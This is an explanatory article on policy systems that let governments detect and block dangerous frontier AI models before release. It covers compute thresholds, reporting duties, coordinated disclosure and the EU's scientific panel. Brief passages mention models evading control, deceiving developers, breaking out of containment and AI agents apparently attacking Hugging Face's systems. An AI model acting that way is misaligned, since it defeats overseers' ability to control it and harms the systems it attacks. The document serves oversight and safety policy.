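# Early-warning systems for stopping dangerous AI models before public release

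## What an early-warning and release-blocking system is

An early-warning and release-blocking system is a set of rules, tests and offices that lets a government learn that a company has built a dangerous AI model and block its public release. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence when they are built. Researchers proposed the main elements of such a system in 2023, and the United States government improvised parts of one in 2026.

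An early-warning and release-blocking system is needed because a developer learns what its model can do before anyone else does. It runs the training, controls the only copies and carries out the first tests. Officials see what the developer shows them or what the law requires it to hand over. By the time independent experts can examine the model freely, the public usually has it too, and some releases are irreversible because no order to a developer can retrieve copies already on other people's computers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) discusses the case of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service before publishing its weights, the numbers that make the model work. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

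A government that blocks a model before release is always judging on incomplete evidence, because users find abilities and faults that testers missed, sometimes years later. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, as saying that a developer must put a model before a million people to discover some of what it can do.

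### The five parts

Such a system needs five things:

1. A signal: information that reaches the government and shows that a possibly dangerous model exists or is on its way.
2. A test of whether the model can do, or help someone do, specific and seriously harmful things. The field calls this a dangerous-capability evaluation.
3. A decision, by someone with the authority to make it, on whether the danger is too great.
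4. A hold, meaning a temporary bar on releasing the model or on widening access to it.
5. An end to the hold, on terms that the developer can know and meet.

An imaginary company, Alder, is halfway through training its model, Alder 4, when its engineers test an unfinished copy and find that it writes working attacks on older server software about as well as a professional does. That result crosses a warning threshold, which is set below the dangerous level of capability and requires the company to alert the government. Government testers receive the finished model eight weeks before the planned launch. They work hard to bring out its best performance, a process called elicitation, and by the fifth week Alder 4 is breaking into simulated hospital networks without help. This is above the stop threshold, the level at which a release may not go ahead, so the head of the agency orders a sixty-day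 hold. During the hold, makers of hospital software get the model as trusted partners, selected organisations that receive it before the public so that they can repair their defences. Alder builds filters to block requests for attacks, and the testers try for two weeks to get past them without success. The agency then ends the hold, and Alder opens the model to verified businesses first and to everyone else a month later.

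Any of those steps could have gone wrong. Alder's engineers might have tested the unfinished copy carelessly and reported nothing. The government's testers might have lacked the skill to find the attacks, or the agency's head might have lacked the legal power to act on their findings. The filters might have failed a week after launch.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of text, then trains it further, for example to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer doesn't choose the resulting abilities one by one. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, but Anderljung and colleagues point out that particular skills have sometimes appeared suddenly, so a developer has to test for them.

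A developer's own staff often use a model before its public release, which is called internal deployment. Outside contractors may be testing it at the same time, so the line between development and deployment is blurry. A thief can also steal the model before any launch. What a model can do keeps changing after release, because the developer may give it new tools or train it on new data, and users may find better ways to prompt it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that it solved problems much better when a prompt led it through the steps one at a time. A test result therefore describes a model together with the tools and methods available when it was tested.

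Developers can slow down at any of these stages, and Anthropic recently did so at several. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training for the company's latest model, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In the same essay, quoted in Johnson's (2026) *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he wrote that Anthropic had limited its own use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests, were good enough. Anthropic chose these measures itself and can reverse them.

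### Hosted models and open weights

Most people use a frontier model through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, add filters or switch the model off. An open-weight model is one whose weights, or parameters, anyone can download. Whoever has the files and enough computing power can run the model unmonitored and train it further. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) notes how easily an outsider can retrain an open model for phishing or hacking. To publish a risky model safely, a developer would have to harden it against both misuse and such retraining.

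Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, conceded in the same document that it is not impartial on this issue. The case for openness is substantial. Anderljung and colleagues, who want tighter handling of the most dangerous models, still call open release an important public good because it makes AI cheaper and lets academics study large models and hold developers to account. But a release-blocking system affects open-weight developers most, because an agency that is unsure about a hosted model can allow its release and monitor it, but cannot reverse the release of open weights.

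Even a successful hold mostly delays the danger. Anderljung and colleagues found in 2023 that other groups commonly reproduced or surpassed a newly announced model within one to two years. In November 2026, Amodei estimated shorter gaps, with American companies rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The decision to hold a model should therefore depend on its marginal risk, which is the danger its release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If three comparable models are already on the market, holding back a fourth reduces the danger very little.

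### Capability and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do at its best. Safeguards are the measures that keep people from misusing it, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and checks on who the user is. Two products can have the same capability but different safeguards. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* explains. Fable 5 is for the general public, while Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted.

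Testers have to examine both what a model can do and what it is willing to do. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one. A jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, can expose that ability. Anderljung and colleagues write that developers keep closing off jailbreaks and users keep finding new ones. They add that developers may not know every ability they have to guard.

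*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) discusses propensity, a model's tendency to apply its capabilities harmfully without anyone asking it to. Its rule of thumb is to assume the worst about propensity. If a model's capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, either through a malicious user or through the model's own bad behavior, developers should treat it as highly dangerous and release it only with very strong controls against misuse and strong evidence that it behaves as intended. This cautious rule makes release depend heavily on safeguards, because a model can cross a dangerous capability level and still be fit for release if its safeguards hold.

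### False alarms and misses

Any test can produce a false alarm, where a safe model is held back, or a miss, where an unsafe one is released. Lowering a test's threshold for stopping a release causes more false alarms and fewer misses, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better test.

Anthropic's 2024 document describes a two-stage way to manage this problem. Developers would first run a fast, automated screen for a wide range of dangers, tuned to avoid missing dangerous models. Human experts would then examine only the flagged models more slowly. To see why the second stage matters, suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that the screen catches all 5 but also flags a fifth of the safe ones. It would flag 24 models, 19 of them safe, so a government that imposed holds based on the screen alone would be wrong about four times in five.

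The two errors do different kinds of harm. A miss can lead to an attack, and if the model's weights are open, nobody can undo the release. A false alarm loses revenue and delays useful work, including security work. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported that when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it complained that government control of access kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. A mistaken hold can end as soon as someone notices the mistake, which is a reason to accept more false alarms when the possible harm is very large. That reason is weaker if holds are frequent or have no clear end.

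### Where the idea came from

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters that could write a coherent page of text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam, and would publish only a much smaller version, of about 120 million parameters. It then released versions of about 350 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Partners in AI and security research received the biggest versions early. OpenAI called this staged release, a term that now usually means opening a single model to one group of users after another.

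OpenAI also had to decide when to stop withholding the larger versions of GPT-2. In May, its considerations included how soon others would build an equal model and whether anyone was misusing the versions already released. In August, it said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might still change its plan. By November, readers had given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the next-largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and other groups had meanwhile released larger models.

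People still disagree about what the episode proved. Some AI researchers thought it a wise precaution and others a publicity stunt, as The Decoder recalled in 2026, and Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, treats it as the start of a routine that AI companies have repeated. The lack of misuse doesn't settle the question, because we would expect it both if the caution had worked and if GPT-2 had never been dangerous. One company, OpenAI, gave the warning, ran or arranged the tests, made the decision and chose when to end the hold. It also urged governments to start measuring the progress of AI capabilities. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) contains an early proposal to move one of these powers outside the company. A neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, would choose who gets early access, so that testers need not fear losing it over unflattering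 findings.

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, described how testing could warn of models capable of extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine capabilities that might lead to such harm, including cyber-attack, help with weapons, deception and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. Before a big training run, developers would test the previous generation and small experimental models, and use the results to forecast what the new model will be able to do. They would then test the new model at regular intervals while it trains. If a result is worrying, the developer should delay or pause the run until it understands the cause, changes its methods or settles for a weaker model. Regulators could set a minimum period for testing before release and, in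 a mature system, might have to approve risky training runs. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that forecasts are weakened by the fact that some capabilities appear only at larger scale, and they warned that too much faith in test results could lead developers to release risky models.

Testing a model does not give anyone the power to act on the result, a problem that Anderljung and colleagues addressed the same year. They argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, visibility for regulators (through compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers), and ways of making developers comply, ranging from voluntary certification through fines to licensing. Under licensing, a developer needs government approval before release, whereas fines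 come only after a violation. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI and possibly excessive for the models of 2023, and they warned that regulation can strengthen the companies already in the lead.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos because the model was skilled at hacking, the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Security experts disagreed about how far Mythos went beyond earlier models, but the British government's AI Security Institute found that it completed 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could do before April 2025. By May all five major American developers had agreed to let a federal testing centre examine their models before release, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI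 models* reported. The federal government later intervened in the releases of Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, although Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June, provided only for voluntary review. As of October the administration had not published the framework under that order, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In an essay of 30 November, Amodei called for laws that would require testing and prohibit training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

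## Choosing which models and dangers to cover

A government can't examine every AI model, so a law that can block releases has to specify which models developers must report, test or submit for review. These are called covered models. Lawmakers can define them by the amount of computation used in training, the size of the developer, or what the model can do. Most actual rules combine two of these criteria.

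California's SB 53 (2025), the state's law on frontier models, contains useful standards for comparing the options. Every year from 2027, officials must review the law's definitions, favouring ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before it trains or releases a model. Training compute meets all three standards fairly well, while capability, which is what people are actually worried about, meets them poorly.

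### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models with more training compute generally perform better. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists the practical reasons for using compute as a stand-in for capability: regulators can measure it, detect it and deny people access to it, and only a few companies make the chips that provide it.

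The European Union set its line at 10^25 operations used in training. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above that line has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the line or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission may also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data.

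The main advantage of a compute test is that it can be applied before there is a model to test. Developers allocate computing resources before a training run, so they can know in advance that a model will cross the line (Recital 112, part of the Act's preamble). A compute test also catches models with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

SB 53 sets a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. That closes one loophole, but *Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a model it already has, or use much more computation at inference, when the model answers. In the paper's illustration, a capability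 that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. None of the rules the paper surveyed counts inference computation.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests using a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But users decide after release how much inference to pay for, so a developer can't calculate this sum in advance. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that this loophole is limited if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, because only the owners of large computing clusters could then get them.

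Distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to stay below a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. The Commission's guidelines partly address this. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), regulators count the original model's compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model.

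### How a compute line drifts

A fixed compute line also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then matching the capability of today's 10^25-operation model will take 10^25 / *g*^*t* operations after *t* years. If *g* is 3, that is 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, after two years. If *g* is 6, it is 10^25 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23. Either model would be well under the EU's line.

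| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 50 times | 2.0 × 10^23 | 4.0 × 10^21 | 8.0 × 10^19 |

Nobody knows which row is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the improvement at roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, guesses about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies that the compute needed halves every two months.

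The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks soon become too easy to compare models over time, so some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Ho found that the error bars on published estimates ran from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. He also reports a criticism that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than one of his own papers estimated.

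Some evidence suggests that small developers benefit less from this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefits grow with scale. In one of its comparisons, as Ho describes it, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, developers with little compute get a smaller boost, and dangerous models will take longer to fall below the compute threshold. It would be unwise to base a law on this pattern, however, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and the results for larger models are extrapolations. Distillation also has the opposite effect, since it helps small developers copy what large ones have built.

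Meanwhile, training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about 5 times a year, or 25 times in two years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fixed compute threshold therefore comes to cover many models far behind the frontier while missing new ones as capable as those it originally targeted. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold within months. France and Germany had already pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*.

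A government that wants to watch only the most capable models should raise the threshold as the frontier advances, while one that wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should lower it. The argument for raising it is that a model no more capable than those of two years ago usually adds little danger. But if those older models were available only behind safeguards, a small open-weight model that matches them could be the first of its capability that anyone can use without restriction.

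Either way, someone has to keep the threshold current. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, which the Commission can do without a new act of parliament. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026. California's officials can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That criticism seems too harsh for a threshold that only triggers a notice, but fair for one that decides which models a government may stop.

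### The developer's size

A size test spares start-ups and universities the cost of rules meant for the largest companies. SB 53 applies its heavier duties to a "large frontier developer", one that has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from avoiding the test by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

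A developer can apply this test before training a model by checking last year's accounts. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has no product yet would fall below the threshold. Anthropic (2026) addressed that gap in the framework it proposed in June, which would apply to a company that develops models requiring more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

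One objection is that both rules exempt small developers of dangerous models. This objection is fairly weak at present for models built from scratch. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which few small companies could afford. The objection is much stronger for companies that modify other people's models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the compute needed for fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of that used in the original training, so a start-up could take a powerful open-weight model and retrain it for hacking. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself used or intends to use, so the start-up would probably fall outside the law.

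Efficiency gains will strengthen the objection. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require more legislation.

The two rules also treat small developers differently. Under SB 53, a small company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company that does not meet the size test has no obligations under the framework, however dangerous its model is.

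Lowering the revenue threshold wouldn't solve this, because a start-up with a dangerous model may have no revenue. It would be better to let regulators designate individual models regardless of the developer's size, as the Commission can under the AI Act. Company size is a poor basis for deciding whether a government may stop a model, though it is a sensible one for deciding how much paperwork a company must do.

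### Measured capability

The United States government uses a capability test to choose which models to cover. Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of sensitive government systems, decides which models are "covered frontier models". The order sets no minimum for compute or revenue, so a start-up's retrained model could qualify. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework was for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for minor new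 versions.

The weakness of this approach is that testers can't measure a model until it exists. Developers can ask the government to assess models still under development, but the order doesn't require it, and a developer that never submits its model may avoid designation until release. A test can also underrate a model if the testers fail to bring out its best performance.

Developers also complain that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark they "can't see or contest", in the words of Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank (Breaking Defense, 2026). They can't plan around such a threshold as they can around a published compute figure. Europe's capability test is public, but the method for applying it was slow to develop. In October 2025, the European Commission (2025) was still publishing outside studies on how to identify high-impact capabilities.

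A compute threshold and capability tests work best in sequence. Alder, the imaginary company, would notify the government when it planned a training run above the compute threshold, giving officials time to prepare. Any restrictions would then depend on the results of Alder 4's hacking tests. Officials would have a separate power to designate smaller models that never crossed the threshold. Anthropic also expects that governments may need a capability threshold as the compute required for dangerous models falls.

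### Which dangers to cover

A government also has to choose which dangers to test for, and every addition to the list requires its own experts, tests and thresholds. Anthropic's framework selects dangers that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. There are four:

- **Biological weapons:** a model could help someone make or release a dangerous pathogen.
- **Cyberattack:** a model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, or help a person do so.
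- **Loss of control:** a model could act against its developer's wishes and evade attempts to stop it.
- **Automated research:** a model could do the work of AI researchers, among others, and so speed up the arrival of the other three dangers.

Unlike other dangers, automated research need not injure anyone directly. Barnett still argues for restraining models capable of it, because a model that accelerates AI development may help produce a catastrophically dangerous successor.

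SB 53 has a narrower list. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The list leaves out automated research. It also appears to leave out cyberattacks in which a person closely directs the model, although these are among the most obvious misuses.

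The American designation covers only cyber capability. Federal News Network traces the order to the hacking skill of recent models, particularly Anthropic's Mythos. Early access for trusted partners also helps most against cyber threats, because defenders can repair software quickly but have no equally quick remedy for a new pathogen.

But a cyber benchmark can miss other dangers. Suppose a new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon but is no better at hacking than its predecessor. The NSA would have no reason to designate it. For this reason, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy urged the government to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, as well as autonomous research, in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*.

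The gap may be smaller in practice, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave each of 179 models a single capability score and found that it predicted results on many different benchmarks fairly well. A cyber threshold would therefore catch some models that are dangerous in other ways. But the study also found that some companies' models did better at coding, and worse at tasks involving images, than their overall scores predicted. The mismatch could be larger for a model built mainly for biology.

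Testing for more dangers produces more false alarms. If each of four independent tests wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe models, about 19 percent of safe models would fail at least one. Following up each flag with a closer examination is a better response to this problem than leaving biological weapons untested.

A company can use a model for automated research without ever releasing it, a problem that better tests alone can't solve. Joe O'Brien, also of the institute, recommended that the NSA benchmark such models too.

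## Getting the warning to government in time

Officials can learn of a dangerous model from its developer, from the developer's staff, from outside researchers or from intelligence agencies. The earliest information is usually the least specific. A notice of planned training arrives before the model exists but contains little information beyond the model's size. A report of an attack gives evidence of what a model can do, but only after the attack has happened.

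### What developers report

The United States briefly required developers to tell the government about training under way or planned, how they protected a model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful abilities. Those tests covered help with biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other dangers. The requirement came from Executive Order 14110, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), and initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

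The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training is slower, but a notice sent on the first day of training might still have left officials only weeks to prepare.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that even while it was in force, companies never had to run particular tests or report particular capabilities, so a company that didn't look for a danger had nothing to report. Its legal basis was also shaky. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) points out that the order relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that the government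 had previously used only for limited surveys of the defence industry.

Hastings-Woodhouse, writing about a possible government-run AI project, recommends three triggers for a report: a regular date, such as the end of each quarter; a set increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency; and a model showing any capability on a list. In 2025, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, through fivefold growth in training compute and threefold gains in efficiency, OpenAI would test about every three months, Anthropic every six and Google DeepMind every eight.

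Developers also have reasons to stay silent. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and found that companies feared reporting to government would leak trade secrets and damage their reputations. In Europe, an open letter summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) criticised the AI Act for resting its most demanding duties on developers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, was adding 38 people as enforcement began in August 2026, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. Until officials can check such claims, they can rely on developers' warnings only when the developer is honest and competent.

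### Incident reports

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, and Anthropic's proposed framework would allow 15 days. O'Brien and colleagues cite cybersecurity rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours and federal agencies one hour.

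A short deadline matters most when harm is spreading, for example after thieves copy a model's weights. It helps little when the concern is a steady rise in capability, because a capability that doubles every four months grows by only about 9 percent in 15 days.

A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

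SB 53 defines incidents mostly as events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, although it includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A company that discovered a dangerous new ability in a routine test would therefore not have to file an incident report. Large developers must separately send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, which could give an earlier warning.

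### Employees, outside researchers and intelligence agencies

While a model is still in training, an employee can reveal what the company has hidden. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report to the EU through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The EU's ordinary complaints tool requires complainants to identify themselves and does not accept reports about breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

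O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI companies' employees and contracted testers in the United States had no whistleblower protection, and that many had signed non-disclosure agreements. SB 53 has since barred retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but its new protections do not cover contractors or most other staff. A report can also reach someone who doesn't understand it. Existing government hotlines do not normally have AI experts to answer them, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend a specialist unit.

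Outside researchers usually make their findings too late to affect a model's release, but they may still warn officials about the next model. Developers invite some researchers to test earlier, and these researchers take legal risks. Someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets might face prosecution, and the only way to prove that a model can design an illegal drug may be to make the drug. A researcher with no trusted place to report a finding may simply publish it, so criminals learn of the capability at the same time as the government.

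If a foreign developer has no duty to report, or ignores one, intelligence agencies may be the only source of information about its models. Large data centres and chip purchases are hard to hide, but they don't reveal what a model can do. An agency that obtains secret test results may be unable to use them openly without exposing how it got them. Executive Order 14110 sought a civilian source of similar information. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for hacking.

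### Coordinated disclosure

With so many possible sources, a warning can easily reach the wrong office or none at all. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a single route, which they call Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. A dual-use capability is one that seriously threatens public safety or security but may also help defenders. The proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. It has four steps:

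1. A "finder" discovers the capability and reports it to the developer and to a central coordinator, ideally a government office. The finder may be the developer itself, a contracted tester, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The coordinator judges what kind of danger the report describes and how serious it is, then passes it to the agency that leads on that danger. For hacking, this would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
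3. The lead agency verifies the report with a working group of other agencies, companies and outside experts. If hundreds or thousands of lives are at risk, responsibility moves up to the President and the National Security Council.
4. The "defenders" act. The developer can restrict access to the model or pause its development, agencies can repair vulnerable systems, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model.

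In the paper's main example, a developer finds partway through a training run that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts CISA, which confirms the result and takes it to the National Security Council while the developer tightens security. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later an adversary builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

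There may be less than a year, since Amodei thinks the American lead over Chinese models is short. Much of that time could pass before a report reaches the people who make the repairs. For the most urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the President to grave threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

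O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They want Congress to require developers to report by set deadlines. The coordinator could be part of the federal AI Safety Institute, which companies might trust more because it belongs to an agency that does not regulate them.

The plan depends on a clear definition of what to report. If the definition is vague, companies may flood the office with trivial reports to avoid liability, or withhold serious ones because they doubt that the law protects them. An office that collects every dangerous finding would also attract spies. Several of the experts interviewed warned that a system built to react to sudden leaps could overlook a danger that grows a little with each model, so they wanted continuous monitoring as well.

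### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The EU has given independent experts a formal way to warn regulators. The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, which would place it under stricter rules.

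The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel can alert the AI Office. A simple majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, must vote for the alert, which must give facts and reasons. The AI Office then has two weeks to close the alert or begin using its powers, which include demanding documents, testing the model and requiring changes. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so a request for more information delays the decision.

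Panel members cannot work for AI developers or hold contracts with them. This protects their independence but leaves them with little inside knowledge. To see a developer's documents, they need the support of a third of the panel (20 members) and then the consent of the AI Office, which has two weeks to consider the request. An alert that relied on such documents could easily take more than a month, counting the developer's time to reply and the two weeks for the alert itself.

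In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every member state could supply an expert on the most advanced models to meet the panel's national quotas. He wanted the Commission to favour people who had tested such models themselves. The regulation lets the Commission leave a country's seat empty if no applicant qualifies.

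There is no public sign that the panel had issued an alert by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes the panel's work without mentioning one. The panel may still have issued an alert, because the regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to publish them. It had helped less formally by contributing to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of containment.

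The AI Office can formally request information without waiting for an alert, and it sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Its authority over unreleased models is less certain. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market. If so, an early alert about a model still inside a laboratory might achieve little.

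### How far ahead to set the warning

A warning threshold has to be far enough below the stop threshold for the government to act before the model crosses both. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a "significant buffer" between them but doesn't give a size. If capability grows steadily, a simple formula gives the time available:

time left = *D* × log₂(*S* / *W*) − testing interval − wait for results − time to decide

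Here *D* is the time that the capability takes to double, *S* is the stop threshold and *W* is the warning threshold.

Suppose the hacking ability of Alder's models doubles every 4 months, and the warning threshold is a quarter of the stop threshold. The ability must double twice to go from the warning threshold to the stop threshold, which takes 8 months. Alder tests every 3 months, so in the worst case its models cross the warning threshold just after a test and nobody notices for 3 months. The results take another month, and the government takes a month more to decide. That leaves 3 months to repair vulnerable systems and strengthen safeguards. If the ability doubles every 89 days instead, the two doublings take slightly less than 6 months, which leaves less than 1 month.

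The table shows the months left under the same assumptions for other warning levels and doubling times.

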